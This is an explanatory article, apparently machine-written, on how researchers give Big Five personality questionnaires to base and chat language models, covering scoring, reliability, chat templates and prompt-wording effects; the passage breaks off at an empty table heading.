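# Giving Big Five personality questionnaires to base and chat language models

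## The questionnaires and the two kinds of model

In a personality questionnaire, people rate how well short statements, such as "I am the life of the party", describe them. Psychologists combine the ratings into scores on a few broad traits. Since about 2022, researchers have also given these questionnaires to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and reported the scores as a profile of the model. Many of these studies use the Big Five, the most widely used model of personality in psychology.

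A person answers a questionnaire item by reading the statement and ticking a box. A language model produces text instead, and whether that text contains a rating depends on the kind of model and on what the researcher wrote around the statement.

### The Big Five

The five traits are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each is a dimension on which everyone has some position, not a personality type. Extraverts are sociable, assertive and energetic. Agreeable people care about others, and conscientious people are orderly and dependable. Neuroticism is the tendency to feel negative emotions such as anxiety and sadness. Openness is the breadth of a person's mental life, including imagination and curiosity about ideas.

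Trait names vary between questionnaires. Soto and John (2017), in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, renamed neuroticism "negative emotionality" because "neurotic" still sounds like a diagnosis. They renamed openness "open-mindedness" because people outside psychology often take openness to mean sociability. Some questionnaires score the opposite end of neuroticism and call it emotional stability.

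The Big Five traits came from the study of words. According to the lexical hypothesis, people coin words for the personal differences that matter to them, so a language's adjectives form a record of those differences. Researchers collected ratings of people on long lists of adjectives and found five broad groups of adjectives whose ratings rose and fell together. This history is relevant to language models because they learn from text. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* that questionnaires built on adjectives may suit such models better than others do, so they treat a questionnaire from a different tradition as the harder test.

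### The main inventories

Psychologists call a questionnaire an inventory and each statement in it an item. Most of the inventories relevant here belong to one of two families.

The first questionnaire came from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain set of more than 3,000 items that anyone may copy, edit or translate without asking. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg presented the pool in 1996 and used it to build the IPIP-NEO, a 300-item inventory meant as a free counterpart to the commercial NEO PI-R. It scores each of the five traits and six narrower facets within each trait. The facets of extraversion, for example, include friendliness, assertiveness and excitement-seeking.

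*Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model* (Johnson, 2014) shortened the IPIP-NEO from 300 items to 120 to make it less demanding for volunteers. Johnson started with the ten items for each facet and the answers of 21,588 people who had taken the long form online. He removed the item that correlated least with the rest of its facet, recalculated the correlations, and repeated this until four items remained. He then read through the remaining items and replaced near-duplicates. For example, "Dislike changes" and "Don't like the idea of change" both remained, so he replaced the second with "Prefer variety to routine".

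The other family is the Big Five Inventory (BFI), which dates from 1991. Its 44 items are adjectives with a little clarification, such as "Is outgoing, sociable", that complete the phrase "I see myself as someone who...". It takes five to ten minutes. Soto and John's revision, the BFI-2, has 60 items and adds 15 facets. *Measuring personality in one minute or less* (Rammstedt and John, 2007) presents a ten-item version, the BFI-10.

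| Inventory | Items | Items per trait | Facets |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPIP-NEO | 300 | 60 | 30 |
| IPIP-NEO-120 | 120 | 24 | 30 |
| BFI | 44 | 8 to 10 | none in the original |
| BFI-2 | 60 | 12 | 15 |
| BFI-10 | 10 | 2 | none |

Respondents normally answer on a five-point Likert scale, an ordered set of options. For IPIP items the options usually run from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate", and for the BFI from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly".

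The instructions for the items are written for people. A sample questionnaire on the IPIP website begins "Describe yourself as you generally are now, not as you wish to be", then asks respondents to compare themselves with people of the same sex and roughly the same age. A language model has no sex or age, so anyone adapting the questionnaire has to drop or replace this instruction. Such changes are fairly harmless with people. According to the same page, the order of the items and the number of response options make little difference to results. That may not be true of language models, whose outputs Serapio-García and colleagues describe as hypersensitive to the wording of the prompt (the text that the model receives).

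The items and scoring keys are freely available on the open web, where much of the training text for language models comes from. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) warn in their review of the field, *Large language model psychometrics*, that a model that has seen the test items in training may reproduce memorized patterns.

### From ratings to a trait score

Agreeing with "I am the life of the party" suggests high extraversion, while agreeing with "I don't talk a lot" suggests low extraversion. Psychologists call the second kind of item reverse-keyed and flip its rating before scoring. On a five-point scale, the flipped rating is 6 minus the original, so 5 becomes 1 and 3 stays the same.

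A short extraversion scale that the IPIP site lists has two items of each sort. Suppose that someone rather quiet fills it in:

| Item | Keying | Rating | Value for scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Am the life of the party. | + | 2 | 2 |
| Talk to a lot of different people at parties. | + | 3 | 3 |
| Don't talk a lot. | – | 4 | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| Keep in the background. | – | 5 | 6 − 5 = 1 |

The values sum to 8, and the trait score is their mean, 2.0, which is on the introverted side. Without the flip, the mean would have been 3.5 and the same person would have looked mildly extraverted. Under the IPIP scoring instructions, the score is the sum, while Serapio-García and colleagues take the mean, which puts scores from long and short scales on the same 1-to-5 range.

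Whether an item is reverse-keyed depends on which end of the trait the scale measures. "Get stressed out easily" counts toward neuroticism in the IPIP-NEO but is reverse-keyed in the 50-item IPIP questionnaire, which scores emotional stability. A researcher who takes the items from one source and the key from another can end up with reversed scores.

Reverse-keyed items also guard against acquiescence, or yea-saying, which is the habit of agreeing with statements whatever their content. If a respondent answers 5 to all four items above, the scored values are 5, 5, 1 and 1, and the mean is 3.0. Any other uniform answer also gives 3.0, because the scale has as many reverse-keyed items as positively keyed ones and their effects cancel. On an unbalanced scale they don't fully cancel. The openness scale of the original BFI has eight positively keyed items and only two reverse-keyed ones, so a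 respondent who answers 5 to everything scores 4.2 and appears very open-minded. The anxiety facet of the IPIP-NEO-120 has no reverse-keyed items, so the same respondent scores 5.

Soto and John balanced every scale of the BFI-2 for this reason. Johnson chose not to balance the 120-item inventory because he thought it more important that the items in each facet correlate closely with one another. Balancing a scale keeps yea-saying out of the average, but a moderate person and someone who agreed with every item can both score 3.0, and they can be distinguished only by their individual ratings.

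### Reliability and validity

Psychologists judge a test by its reliability and its validity. A test is reliable if answers to the items of each scale are consistent with one another and repeating the test would give much the same result. It is valid if the score reflects what the test is meant to measure. A test can be reliable without being valid, like a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy.

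Checking validity takes outside evidence, and Serapio-García and colleagues looked for three kinds. Extraversion scores on the IPIP-NEO, for example, should correlate strongly with extraversion scores on the BFI (convergent validity) and much less with BFI scores for the other four traits (discriminant validity). Each trait should also have the same correlates as it does in people, so high agreeableness, for instance, should come with low scores on a test of aggression (criterion validity). But the test of aggression is itself a questionnaire that the same model fills in, so the team also had models write social media posts and compared the questionnaire scores with the personality that a text-analysis tool found in the posts.

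Reliability is easier to compute. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which measures internal consistency, the degree to which the items of a scale vary together:

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of items, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the ratings on item $i$ across respondents (after flipping), and $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of the respondents' total scores. The formula works because the variance of a total is the sum of the item variances plus twice the covariances of all pairs of items. If the items are uncorrelated, the covariances are zero, the fraction equals 1, and alpha is 0. If respondents who score high on one item also score high on the others, the variance of the totals grows, the fraction shrinks, and alpha rises toward 1.

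If four items each have a variance of 1 and every pair correlates at 0.5, the total has a variance of 4 + 12 × 0.5 = 10, and alpha is 4/3 × (1 − 4/10) = 0.80. With ten such items, alpha rises to 0.91, although the items agree with one another no better. Long scales get high alphas partly because of their length, which is part of the reason Serapio-García and colleagues reported two other statistics alongside alpha. Alpha can also fall below zero when items that should agree tend to move in opposite directions.

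By a common rule of thumb, an alpha of 0.70 is acceptable and 0.90 is excellent. People's answers to the standard inventories typically reach these values. In Johnson's data, the 24-item neuroticism scale of the IPIP-NEO-120 had an alpha of 0.90 and the extraversion scale 0.89, and even the four-item facets all had alphas of at least 0.60.

Alpha can be calculated only if responses vary, as they do across thousands of different people. When one model answers one fixed prompt, every variance in the formula is zero and alpha is undefined. Asking the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in the output, doesn't help much. If each item goes to the model in a separate prompt, the random variation in its answers to one item is unrelated to the variation in its answers to the next, so alpha will be close to zero however sensible the answers are.

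Serapio-García and colleagues solved the problem by varying the prompt. They combined 50 short self-descriptions of imaginary people ("I like to garden. I like photography...") with five ways of introducing the item and five ways of explaining the scale. Each of the 1,250 combinations served as one respondent for the whole inventory. For two items, one of their models still gave the same answer all 1,250 times, and the team had to remove those items before calculating reliability for the affected scales. Alpha calculated from such data measures how coherently a model's answers shift across personas and wordings, which is not quite what it measures in a sample of people.

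### Base models and chat models

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In the notation of Ye and colleagues,

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = f(x_{<t};\theta)$$

where $x_t$ is the next token, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. After "I am the life of the", the token "party" will get a high probability. To produce text, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it, and runs the model again. It can always take the most probable token, which makes the output repeatable, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the random draws are.

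A base model has been trained only to predict the next token in an enormous body of text from websites, books and articles. It continues text, and was not trained specifically to answer questions. To make a chat model, also called an instruction-tuned model, developers train a base model further on a smaller set of examples that people have annotated, or on human judgments of the model's outputs, until it follows instructions and holds a conversation. The chat model still predicts tokens, but in a document formatted with a chat template, which uses fixed markers to separate general instructions, the user's text and the assistant's reply.

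Base and chat models respond differently to a questionnaire item given on its own. Suppose the whole input is "I am the life of the party." The continuations below are invented examples of what each kind of model might produce.

| Kind of model | Possible continuation |
|---|---|
| Base | I love to dance and I'm always the last one to leave. |
| Base, second try | 2. I feel little concern for others. 3. I am always prepared. |
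| Chat | That sounds like fun! What do you enjoy most about parties? |
| Chat, second try | As an AI I don't go to parties, but I'm happy to help you plan one. |

None of the four contains a rating. The base model treated the sentence as the start of a personal profile or a questionnaire, and the chat model treated it as a remark from a user. A researcher can tell the chat model to reply with a number from 1 to 5, and it often will. For the base model, researchers usually write a text that a number would naturally follow.

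Such a text can include worked examples, such as three other statements, each followed by a rating, before the statement of interest. This is called few-shot prompting. A prompt without examples is zero-shot, however long its instructions are. Few-shot prompting relies on what Ye and colleagues call in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples or instructions in its input without any change to its parameters.

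Serapio-García and colleagues gave zero-shot prompts to six pairs of base and chat models, each pair matched in family and size. The chat models' scores were far more consistent than the base models'.

### Why researchers do this, and how it started

Some researchers want to compare systems. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, gave the BFI-2 to six fairly small chat models at a range of temperatures and found that the models differed significantly on every trait except neuroticism. Others want to check whether instructions to adopt a persona work. A company that tells its chatbot to be warm and outgoing, for example, can use a questionnaire to see whether the instruction changed anything. Serapio-García and colleagues tested this systematically with instructions that used adjectives and qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely"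 to set a trait at one of nine levels. In the largest model they tested, the typical score moved by 3.67 points between the lowest and highest levels, out of a possible 4. A third group hopes to use models in place of human survey participants and needs to know whether the models' answers are consistent with one another in the way people's answers are.

The idea of testing machines with psychological tests is much older than language models. Ye and colleagues trace it to a 1964 program that solved parts of intelligence tests, and by the early 2000s it was known as "psychometric AI". Those early tests measured ability and had right answers. Personality questionnaires, which have no right answers, came into use with language models only around 2022.

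*Self-assessment, Exhibition, and Recognition*, a survey by Wen, Yang and colleagues (2024), describes how the first attempts worked around the limits of the models of the time. Caron and Srivastava used BERT, an older kind of model that fills in missing words, so they rewrote the items with a gap for the answer. Pellert and colleagues used models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, and had them pick the response option that best fitted the item. Karra and colleagues let models reply in free text and ran a classifier over the replies. Miotto and colleagues gave GPT-3, the best-known text generator before ChatGPT, a related inventory with six traits instead of five, and the pattern of its answers was inconsistent.

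Chat models made the questionnaires easier to give in 2023, because researchers could present the item and the scale to the model directly, and many more studies followed. Wen and colleagues surveyed the results in 2024 and found no consensus on the personality of even a single model, which they attributed largely to differences in how researchers had asked the questions.

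## Asking a chat model: instructions, templates and wording

Researchers have no standard way to ask a chat model for a rating. They have to decide whether the model should play a person, how to label the answers, and whether to send the items one at a time. Such choices matter little with human respondents, but several of them change a model's scores.

### The parts of the prompt

Most published prompts have the same few parts, though not always in the same order. The prompt below is an invented example of the usual kind.

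| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Marker | (opens the system message) |
| System message | You are taking part in a personality assessment. |
| Persona | You are 34, work as a nurse and play in a band at weekends. |
| Markers | (close the system message and open the user's message) |
| Task instruction | Rate how accurately the following statement describes you. |
| Item | "I am the life of the party." |
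| Response options | Use 1 for very inaccurate, 2 for moderately inaccurate, 3 for neither, 4 for moderately accurate and 5 for very accurate. |
| Output rule | Answer with a single number and nothing else. |
| Markers | (close the user's message and open the assistant's reply) |

The system message comes before the conversation and applies to all of it. Developers use it to supply context, such as the date, or to set a manner of speaking (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Many testers leave it empty or write something neutral.

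Simulating a person requires a persona, but researchers who want the model's default answers omit it. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) puts each of its 30 persona descriptions at the start of the system message. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) describes the person through 20 questionnaire answers, such as "You are the life of the party: Disagree", and then asks how that person would answer a different questionnaire.

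Paper forms have no equivalent of the output rule. Prompts include it so that a program can collect the ratings, because a chat model otherwise tends to put its rating in a sentence or two. Some prompts also include an instruction to answer even when unsure, which is meant to prevent refusals.

### The chat template

The markers in the table are part of the chat template, and every model needs the ones it was trained with. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to widely used software for running open models, compares two chat models built on the same base model, Mistral-7B. One was trained with tags around each user message, and the other with a role name before each message. Either model would perform far worse with the other's markers.

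If the tester forgets the final marker, which opens the assistant's reply, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. On a questionnaire, it could write a second statement instead of a rating. Software can also add the start-of-text marker twice. The tester gets no warning of these mistakes. Hugging Face's *Chat Templates*, a blog post announcing the template feature, describes the damage from a wrong format as "severe, silent performance degradation". Testers can also easily leave out the template by accident. lm-evaluation-harness' *chat templates* shows that in one common testing program, they have to request it with a separate setting.

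Without the chat template, the model receives the same sentences as plain text. It can often still answer, but the answers change, sometimes for the better. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) gave six models 200 maths questions each, and all six did better without the template. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) asked fourteen models for a metaphor about time. Most compared time to a river or a weaver when the template was used, while the answers without it included a mirror, an architect and a currency. In *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026), chat versions of the Qwen2.5 models matched a reference ranking better than their base versions did, with or without the template, but the template made the measured margin much larger for two of the chat models.

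None of these experiments used a personality questionnaire, but the metaphors suggest that a template can make a model more likely to give a few stock answers. A default personality profile might be one of them. A tester who wants to describe a chatbot as its users meet it therefore has a reason to keep the template, because the users' messages go through it too.

Comparing a chat model with its base model is harder, because using the chat template gives the two models different inputs, while omitting it gives the chat model a kind of input that was rare in its later training. *LLM DNA* (2025), which traces family relationships between models from their outputs, argues that omitting the template is fairer, and its predictions were 1 to 3% more accurate without it. For questionnaires, it is safest to report results both with and without the template.

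Templates also control reasoning, the intermediate text that many recent models write before they answer. The formatted prompt in Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* ends with an empty reasoning block at the start of the assistant's reply, so the model answers without reasoning first. Two testers who give the same item to the same model can therefore get answers produced with and without reasoning, depending on a setting that neither may have reported.

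### "I" or "you", letters or digits

Questionnaire items are written in the first person, so in a user's message "I am the life of the party" could refer to the user. Serapio-García and colleagues kept the original wording and put the item in quotation marks. Other researchers rewrite it as "You are the life of the party", which makes clear that the item is about the model but departs from the wording psychologists validated. Two studies discussed below used almost the same template, one with "You" and the other with "I". Neither compared the two forms, so the effect of the pronoun alone is unclear.

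Researchers have studied the response options much more closely. In *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?*, Song, Gupta and colleagues (2023) gave 1,000 IPIP items to GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT base models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. People give much the same answers whether a scale runs from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate" or the other way round. Song and colleagues called this option-order symmetry and argued that a model's scores mean nothing without it. Their proposed test for it applies equally to chat models.

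Personality items have no correct answers, so the team could not choose a prompt the usual way, by trying several wordings and keeping the one that yields the most correct answers. Instead, the team wrote 36 candidate templates and kept, for each model, the one with the highest mutual information between items and answers, meaning the one whose answers depended most on the item.

Even so, the models failed the test when the options had letters. GPT-NeoX-20B scored 3.38 on openness with the original order and 2.62 with the reversed one. A respondent would get exactly those scores by answering "very accurate" to every item the first time and "very inaccurate" to every item the second. Option A was "very accurate" in the original order and "very inaccurate" in the reversed one, so the model evidently chose A almost regardless of its meaning. Without letters, reversing the order hardly changed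 the scores, but only because each model gave the same answer to practically every item.

Chat models are better at connecting a label with its meaning, so one might expect the problem to disappear. Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, gave the 300-item IPIP questionnaire to ChatGPT and three sizes of Llama 2 with prompts from three earlier studies:

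| Prompt | Labels | Place of the item | Scale as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Jiang and colleagues | A to E | before the options | A = very accurate |
| From Miotto and colleagues | 1 to 5 | after the options | 1 = very much like me |
| From Huang and colleagues | 1 to 5, only the ends explained | after the scale | 1 = agree |

The same model's scores varied greatly across the three prompts, and in a large majority of cases the differences were statistically significant for every trait. Reversing the scale also changed the results, most clearly for ChatGPT with the third prompt, when 1 meant "disagree" instead of "agree".

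Gupta and colleagues argue that since there is no correct answer, nobody can say which of the prompts gives the true score. That is hard to dispute. But the prompts differ in labels, layout and phrasing, so the experiment can't show which feature is responsible for the difference in scores. The prompts also aren't perfectly equivalent, because the second introduces the items as descriptions of other people and asks how much each person is like the model, which is a slightly different question.

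Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) ran a larger experiment and reached the opposite conclusion in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*. They combined five instructions, including all three of the above, with five wordings of each item, ten languages, five kinds of label and two option orders. They gave the 44-item BFI to GPT-3.5 Turbo once in each of the 2,500 resulting settings. Most of the profiles were close together, and only 77 (about 3%) were outliers. They then compared the average scores for each instruction, wording, language, kind of label and option order with those of all the other settings. Only 7 of the 135 comparisons showed a difference of more than 0.15 points.

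The two results conflict less than they appear to, because an average over hundreds of settings can hide a problem that arises only in certain combinations. Nearly all the outliers came from Arabic or Chinese prompts that used digits as labels, with 1 meaning strong agreement. Gupta and colleagues' most visible ChatGPT result also involved digits with 1 for agreement, though in English. People usually expect a higher number to mean more of something, and much of the text that models learn from presumably follows that convention.

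Across the 2,500 settings, the standard deviation of GPT-3.5's trait scores was 0.3 to 0.4 points. Huang and colleagues compared this with 0.7 to 0.9 points among people and concluded that the model was more consistent. But the human figure measures how much people differ from one another, while the model's figure measures how much one respondent's scores change when the questionnaire's form changes. An error of 0.3 points would be tolerable in a study of models that differed as much as people do, but it could easily reverse the ranking of two chatbots that differ by 0.2 points.

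### One item at a time, or the whole questionnaire

People fill in a questionnaire from top to bottom and can remember their earlier answers. A tester can reproduce this by asking all the items in one conversation, or can open a fresh context for each item so that the model has no record of the others. Serapio-García and colleagues used fresh contexts. They argue that in a running conversation each answer depends on all the earlier ones, so the order of the items affects the scores. Huang and colleagues put 17 to 27 items, in random order, into each prompt.

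The number of items in a prompt can change a model's scores considerably. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024), GPT-4's scores moved toward the socially desirable end of every trait as the prompt grew from one question to 20. Its scores for extraversion, conscientiousness, openness and agreeableness rose by about 0.75 points, more than one standard deviation among people.

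*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive test of item order. The team gave the BFI and the Short Dark Triad, a questionnaire on darker traits, to more than 20 open chat models. Each model answered the items one by one in a single conversation, and the team repeated this in 250 random orders. The temperature was 0, so only the order could make the answers differ. Larger models were more consistent, but even in those with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same item had a standard deviation above 0.3 points.

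The team then compared running conversations with fresh contexts. They had to vary the wording of the items, because at temperature 0 the order cannot affect a model that sees each item alone. Conversation history made the answers much more variable in the 19 models below 50 billion parameters, but less variable in the four larger models. Larger models may be better at keeping their answers consistent with earlier ones, while in smaller models an odd early answer may disrupt later ones. The pattern needs confirmation because the comparison included only four large models.

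Asking each item in a fresh context keeps the items from influencing one another and lets researchers trace an odd score to a particular item. However, the human norms used for comparison come from people who saw the whole questionnaire, and chatbot users normally ask questions within a longer conversation, so giving all the items in one conversation is closer to both situations.

Earlier turns in the conversation can affect a model's answers even if they had nothing to do with personality. *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023) put simulated conversations, such as correcting grammar or telling a joke, before an IPIP questionnaire and found significant shifts in most traits, though smaller ones than in questionnaires about values. *Stable Personas* (2026) followed models playing a persona through longer conversations. The models' own questionnaire answers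 moved by 0.2 points or less on average between the 6th and the 18th turn, while observer ratings of the strongest personas fell by 2.7 to 4 points. The models kept reporting the persona even as their writing showed less of it, so a steady questionnaire score is weak evidence of steady behaviour.

### Temperature, repeated runs and reasoning

At temperature 0 a model gives its most probable answer every time, so a second run adds almost nothing. Gupta and colleagues set the temperature to 0.01, arguing that the most frequent answer in five or ten random runs would just be the most probable one. That is true, but the average answer can be different. If a model has a 60% chance of answering 4 and a 40% chance of answering 2, the most probable answer is 4 and the average is 3.2.

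Other teams repeat their questions under several conditions. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) used three system prompts, three temperatures and three runs of each combination, for 27 answers per item. According to *The Price of Format* (2025), raising the temperature makes outputs more varied, but much less so when the prompt uses a full chat template.

Repeating an identical prompt measures how much a score varies at random, but not how much it depends on the prompt. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) had models answer a clinical questionnaire in the role of a patient. In 30% of the combinations of item and condition, the score was identical in all 50 runs. Yet when the researchers added nine exchanges of neutral conversation, the scores drifted upward in four of five models. In *PTCBENCH* (2026), five runs in a neutral setting gave nearly the same Big Five profile each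 time, but the profile changed when the prompt placed the model in a particular location or described an event.

Tosato and colleagues compared answers with and without reasoning for Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude models, again over many item orders, and found that the answers varied more with reasoning in all three families. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, answers varied more as the reasoning effort rose from low to high. Yet with more reasoning, most of the Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models also gave a higher probability to each answer they chose. The team's explanation is that a model writes a different justification each time, and each justification leads firmly to its own conclusion.

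Part of the effect may come from the sampling temperature. Reasoning models work poorly at temperature 0, so the team ran this comparison at 0.6, with and without reasoning. A long chain of reasoning contains many randomly chosen tokens, and any of them can make two runs diverge. The experiment doesn't separate that randomness from the effect of item order, but either way, one run of a reasoning model is a poor guide to its average answer.

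### Building a population of respondents

Because reliability statistics need answers that vary from one respondent to the next, Serapio-García and colleagues built variation into the prompt, which had three main pieces. A preamble contained the persona and introduced the item, the item itself followed, and an ending explained the scale:

| Piece | Example | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Persona instruction | For the following task, respond in a way that matches this description: | 1 |
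| Biographic description | I like to garden. I like to read. | 50 |
| Item instruction | Thinking about the statement, | 5 |
| Item | "I see myself as someone who is talkative", | 419 |
| Ending | please rate how much you agree on a scale from 1 to 5 (with each number explained): | 5 |

Each combination had one simulated respondent, for a total of 1,250, and each respondent answered 419 items. Of these items, 300 came from the IPIP-NEO, 44 from the BFI and 75 from tests of emotion, aggression, values and creativity. That is 523,750 responses per model.

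Every respondent keeps the same description and equivalent wordings from one questionnaire to the next, so that its scores can be paired. Correlating extraversion on the IPIP-NEO with extraversion on the BFI requires both scores from each of many respondents. If scores varied only because of random sampling, the 17th run of one test would have no connection with the 17th run of the other, and the correlation would be close to zero even if both tests worked perfectly.

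Gupta and colleagues reject the whole procedure, comparing it to having one person take a test many times while pretending to be different people, and then declaring the test reliable. The comparison is fair if someone reads the statistics as evidence that the model has its own personality, but weaker if they read them only as a test of whether the model can play many characters and answer coherently for each. A person would need to understand the 419 items to do that.

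The population is also less varied than 1,250 different people would be. The descriptions come from a collection of short profiles written for research on dialogue, and most of them concern jobs, food, pets and hobbies. A few mention personality directly, such as by calling the person very shy or well organized. Some are nearly identical, including two about an east Asian man named Tom who loves pizza and two about an aspiring photographer who is a widow. Each description also appears 25 times with only small changes in the surrounding words. Serapio-García and colleagues acknowledge that this is not enough independent variation for a conventional factor analysis, which psychologists use to check whether the items fall into the expected five groups.

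The changes to the scale were also mild. For instance, one ending asks how much the respondent agrees, and another asks how much the respondent agrees or disagrees. The endings listed for the two personality questionnaires all use digits that run from low to high. The reliability figures therefore show that the scores can remain reliable when the phrasing changes slightly, but they don't cover the changes of label and order that caused problems in other experiments.

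### How much of an answer comes from the wording

A shift of half a point means little until one knows how much the score moves when the persona changes. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, designed an experiment to compare the two. They took five personas and wrote or collected five versions of each of four parts of the prompt:

| Part | The five versions |
|---|---|
| Persona wording | the original description and four paraphrases |
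| Task instruction | five instructions adapted from earlier studies |
| Item wording | the original item and four paraphrases, such as "Is talkative" and "Is often chatting" |
| Option symbols | 1–5, I–V, A–E, a–e, x1–x5 |

Each combination of persona and item has 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 prompts that should yield the same answer, so the five personas give 3,125 prompts per item. The team used these prompts for the 44 items of the BFI and for the Short Dark Triad. They tested 13 instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen3, Ministral-3 and Gemma-4 families, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and reasoning switched off.

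Instead of a single rating, the team recorded the probability that a model gave to each of the five options. They compared these distributions with the 1-Wasserstein distance. Imagine the probabilities as five heaps of sand, one on each point of the scale. The distance between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one set of heaps into the other, where moving all the sand by one step counts as 1. On a five-point scale it equals

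$$W_1(P,Q) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} \left| F_P(k) - F_Q(k) \right|$$

where $F_P(k)$ is the probability of a rating of $k$ or lower under the first prompt, and $F_Q(k)$ is the same under the second. Suppose one prompt leads to an even split between 3 and 4, and another to an even split between 4 and 5. The cumulative probabilities differ by 0.5 at rating 3 and by 0.5 at rating 4, so the distance is 1. The measure takes the order of the options into account, so a change from 1 to 5 counts four times as much as a change from 4 to 5.

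On the BFI, two prompts with the same meaning and the same persona typically put a model's answer half a step to one full step apart. The averages for the smallest and largest model of each family were as follows:

| Family | Smallest model | Displacement | Largest model | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 1B | 0.82 | 8B | 0.58 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B | 1.05 | 14B | 0.58 |
| Ministral-3 | 3B | 0.50 | 14B | 0.59 |
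| Gemma-4 | E2B | 0.54 | E4B | 0.64 |

Size helped in the Llama and Qwen3 families but not in the other two. In most models, changing the task instruction or the option symbols affected the answers more than paraphrasing the item or the persona did. Qwen models were especially sensitive to the instruction and Llama models to the symbols. This is awkward for the field because the choice between "4" and "D" has nothing to do with personality, unlike the wording of an item.

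These distances apply to single items. A trait score averages eight to ten BFI items, and shifts in different directions partly cancel out, so trait scores would probably move less. Some very small models hardly reacted to certain parts of the prompt. Schwager and colleagues attribute this to a failure to process those parts rather than to robustness.

The team next calculated what share of the total variation in the answers each of the five components explained. They combined the four that should not matter into an artifact share:

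$$\text{artifact share} = \frac{R^2_{\text{persona wording}} + R^2_{\text{instruction}} + R^2_{\text{item wording}} + R^2_{\text{symbols}}}{R^2_{\text{persona wording}} + R^2_{\text{instruction}} + R^2_{\text{item wording}} + R^2_{\text{symbols}} + R^2_{\text{persona}}}$$

Each $R^2$ is the share of variation that one component explains, and the last one is for the persona. An artifact share above 50% means that the wording and symbols together explain more than the persona does, which was true of most items in most models. The persona explained almost nothing in the smallest models and more in larger ones, but some items still had artifact shares above 50% at 14 billion parameters. The results were worse on the Short Dark Triad, where the median artifact share was 80 to 100% in most models.

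Using 50% as the threshold slightly exaggerates the result, because the artifact share combines four components of the prompt, while the persona is only one. If all five were equally influential, the artifact share would be 80%, so at 60% the persona could still matter more than any other single component. That is still a poor result for a psychological test, in which the symbols and instructions should explain almost nothing.

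The choice of personas may also have weakened their effect. They come from a public collection of invented Americans, and the paper's example is a 28-year-old who likes street photography, yoga and coding late at night. It isn't obvious how such a person would rate "Is talkative". Five personas with sharply different personalities would probably have produced a larger persona effect and a smaller artifact share.

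The versions also aren't all perfectly equivalent. One instruction includes a sample question about enjoying time with others, which could influence the extraversion items. One paraphrase replaces a habit of putting off financial reviews with financial struggles. However, the persona paraphrases had little effect in most models, and changing the option symbols doesn't change the meaning.

The experiment covered only small open models, because the method needs access to their probabilities, and Schwager and colleagues don't claim that the result holds for large commercial chatbots. It didn't examine reasoning, the order of the options, or whether the persona is in the system or user message. It also had no human comparison group, although people react somewhat to a questionnaire's format too. The probabilities of the answer tokens can also differ from what a model writes when it answers freely.

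Rewording the items alone would not solve the problem. Tosato and colleagues rewrote the BFI and Short Dark Triad items that assume the respondent has a human life, changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", for example, but the answers varied about as much as before. Schwager and colleagues suggest, but have not yet tried, averaging a persona's answers over all 625 prompts so that the effects of wording largely cancel out, then comparing the result with real people's answers to the same questionnaire.

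## Asking a base model: examples, unfinished sentences and their side effects

A prompt for a chat model relies on the model following instructions. A base model only continues a document, so the tester has to write one in which a rating comes next.

### How a base model continues an instruction

Suppose a tester takes a prompt written for a chat model, removes the chat template's markers and gives the rest to a base model. The prompt asks for a rating of "I am the life of the party", lists five options and ends "Answer with a single number and nothing else." Text like this could come from several kinds of document, and the model spreads its probability over continuations that fit each kind. The continuations below are invented.

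| Possible continuation | Document it would suit |
|---|---|
| 2. "I feel little concern for others." 3. "I am always prepared." | a blank questionnaire |
| Items of this kind measure extraversion, which psychologists define as... | a handout on personality tests |
| I put 4 for this one but my sister put 1, which is so her. | a forum thread |
| 4 | a completed form |

Only the last is a usable answer. The blank questionnaire is also a likely continuation, because the IPIP items are on the open web as long lists without answers. It causes the most misleading errors, since a program that looks for the first digit in the output would read the "2" that numbers the next item as a rating of 2.

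The instruction still helps because it makes some documents more likely than others. Larger and newer base models often give a number, probably because their training text contains many questions followed by answers, including published conversations with chatbots. But they don't always, so most researchers change the prompt, restrict the output, or both.

### Unfinished sentences

The simplest change is to end the prompt with a completion stem, an unfinished sentence that a rating would complete. *The Personality Illusion* did this with six base models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Its prompt for each BFI item had no worked examples:

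| Piece | Wording | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
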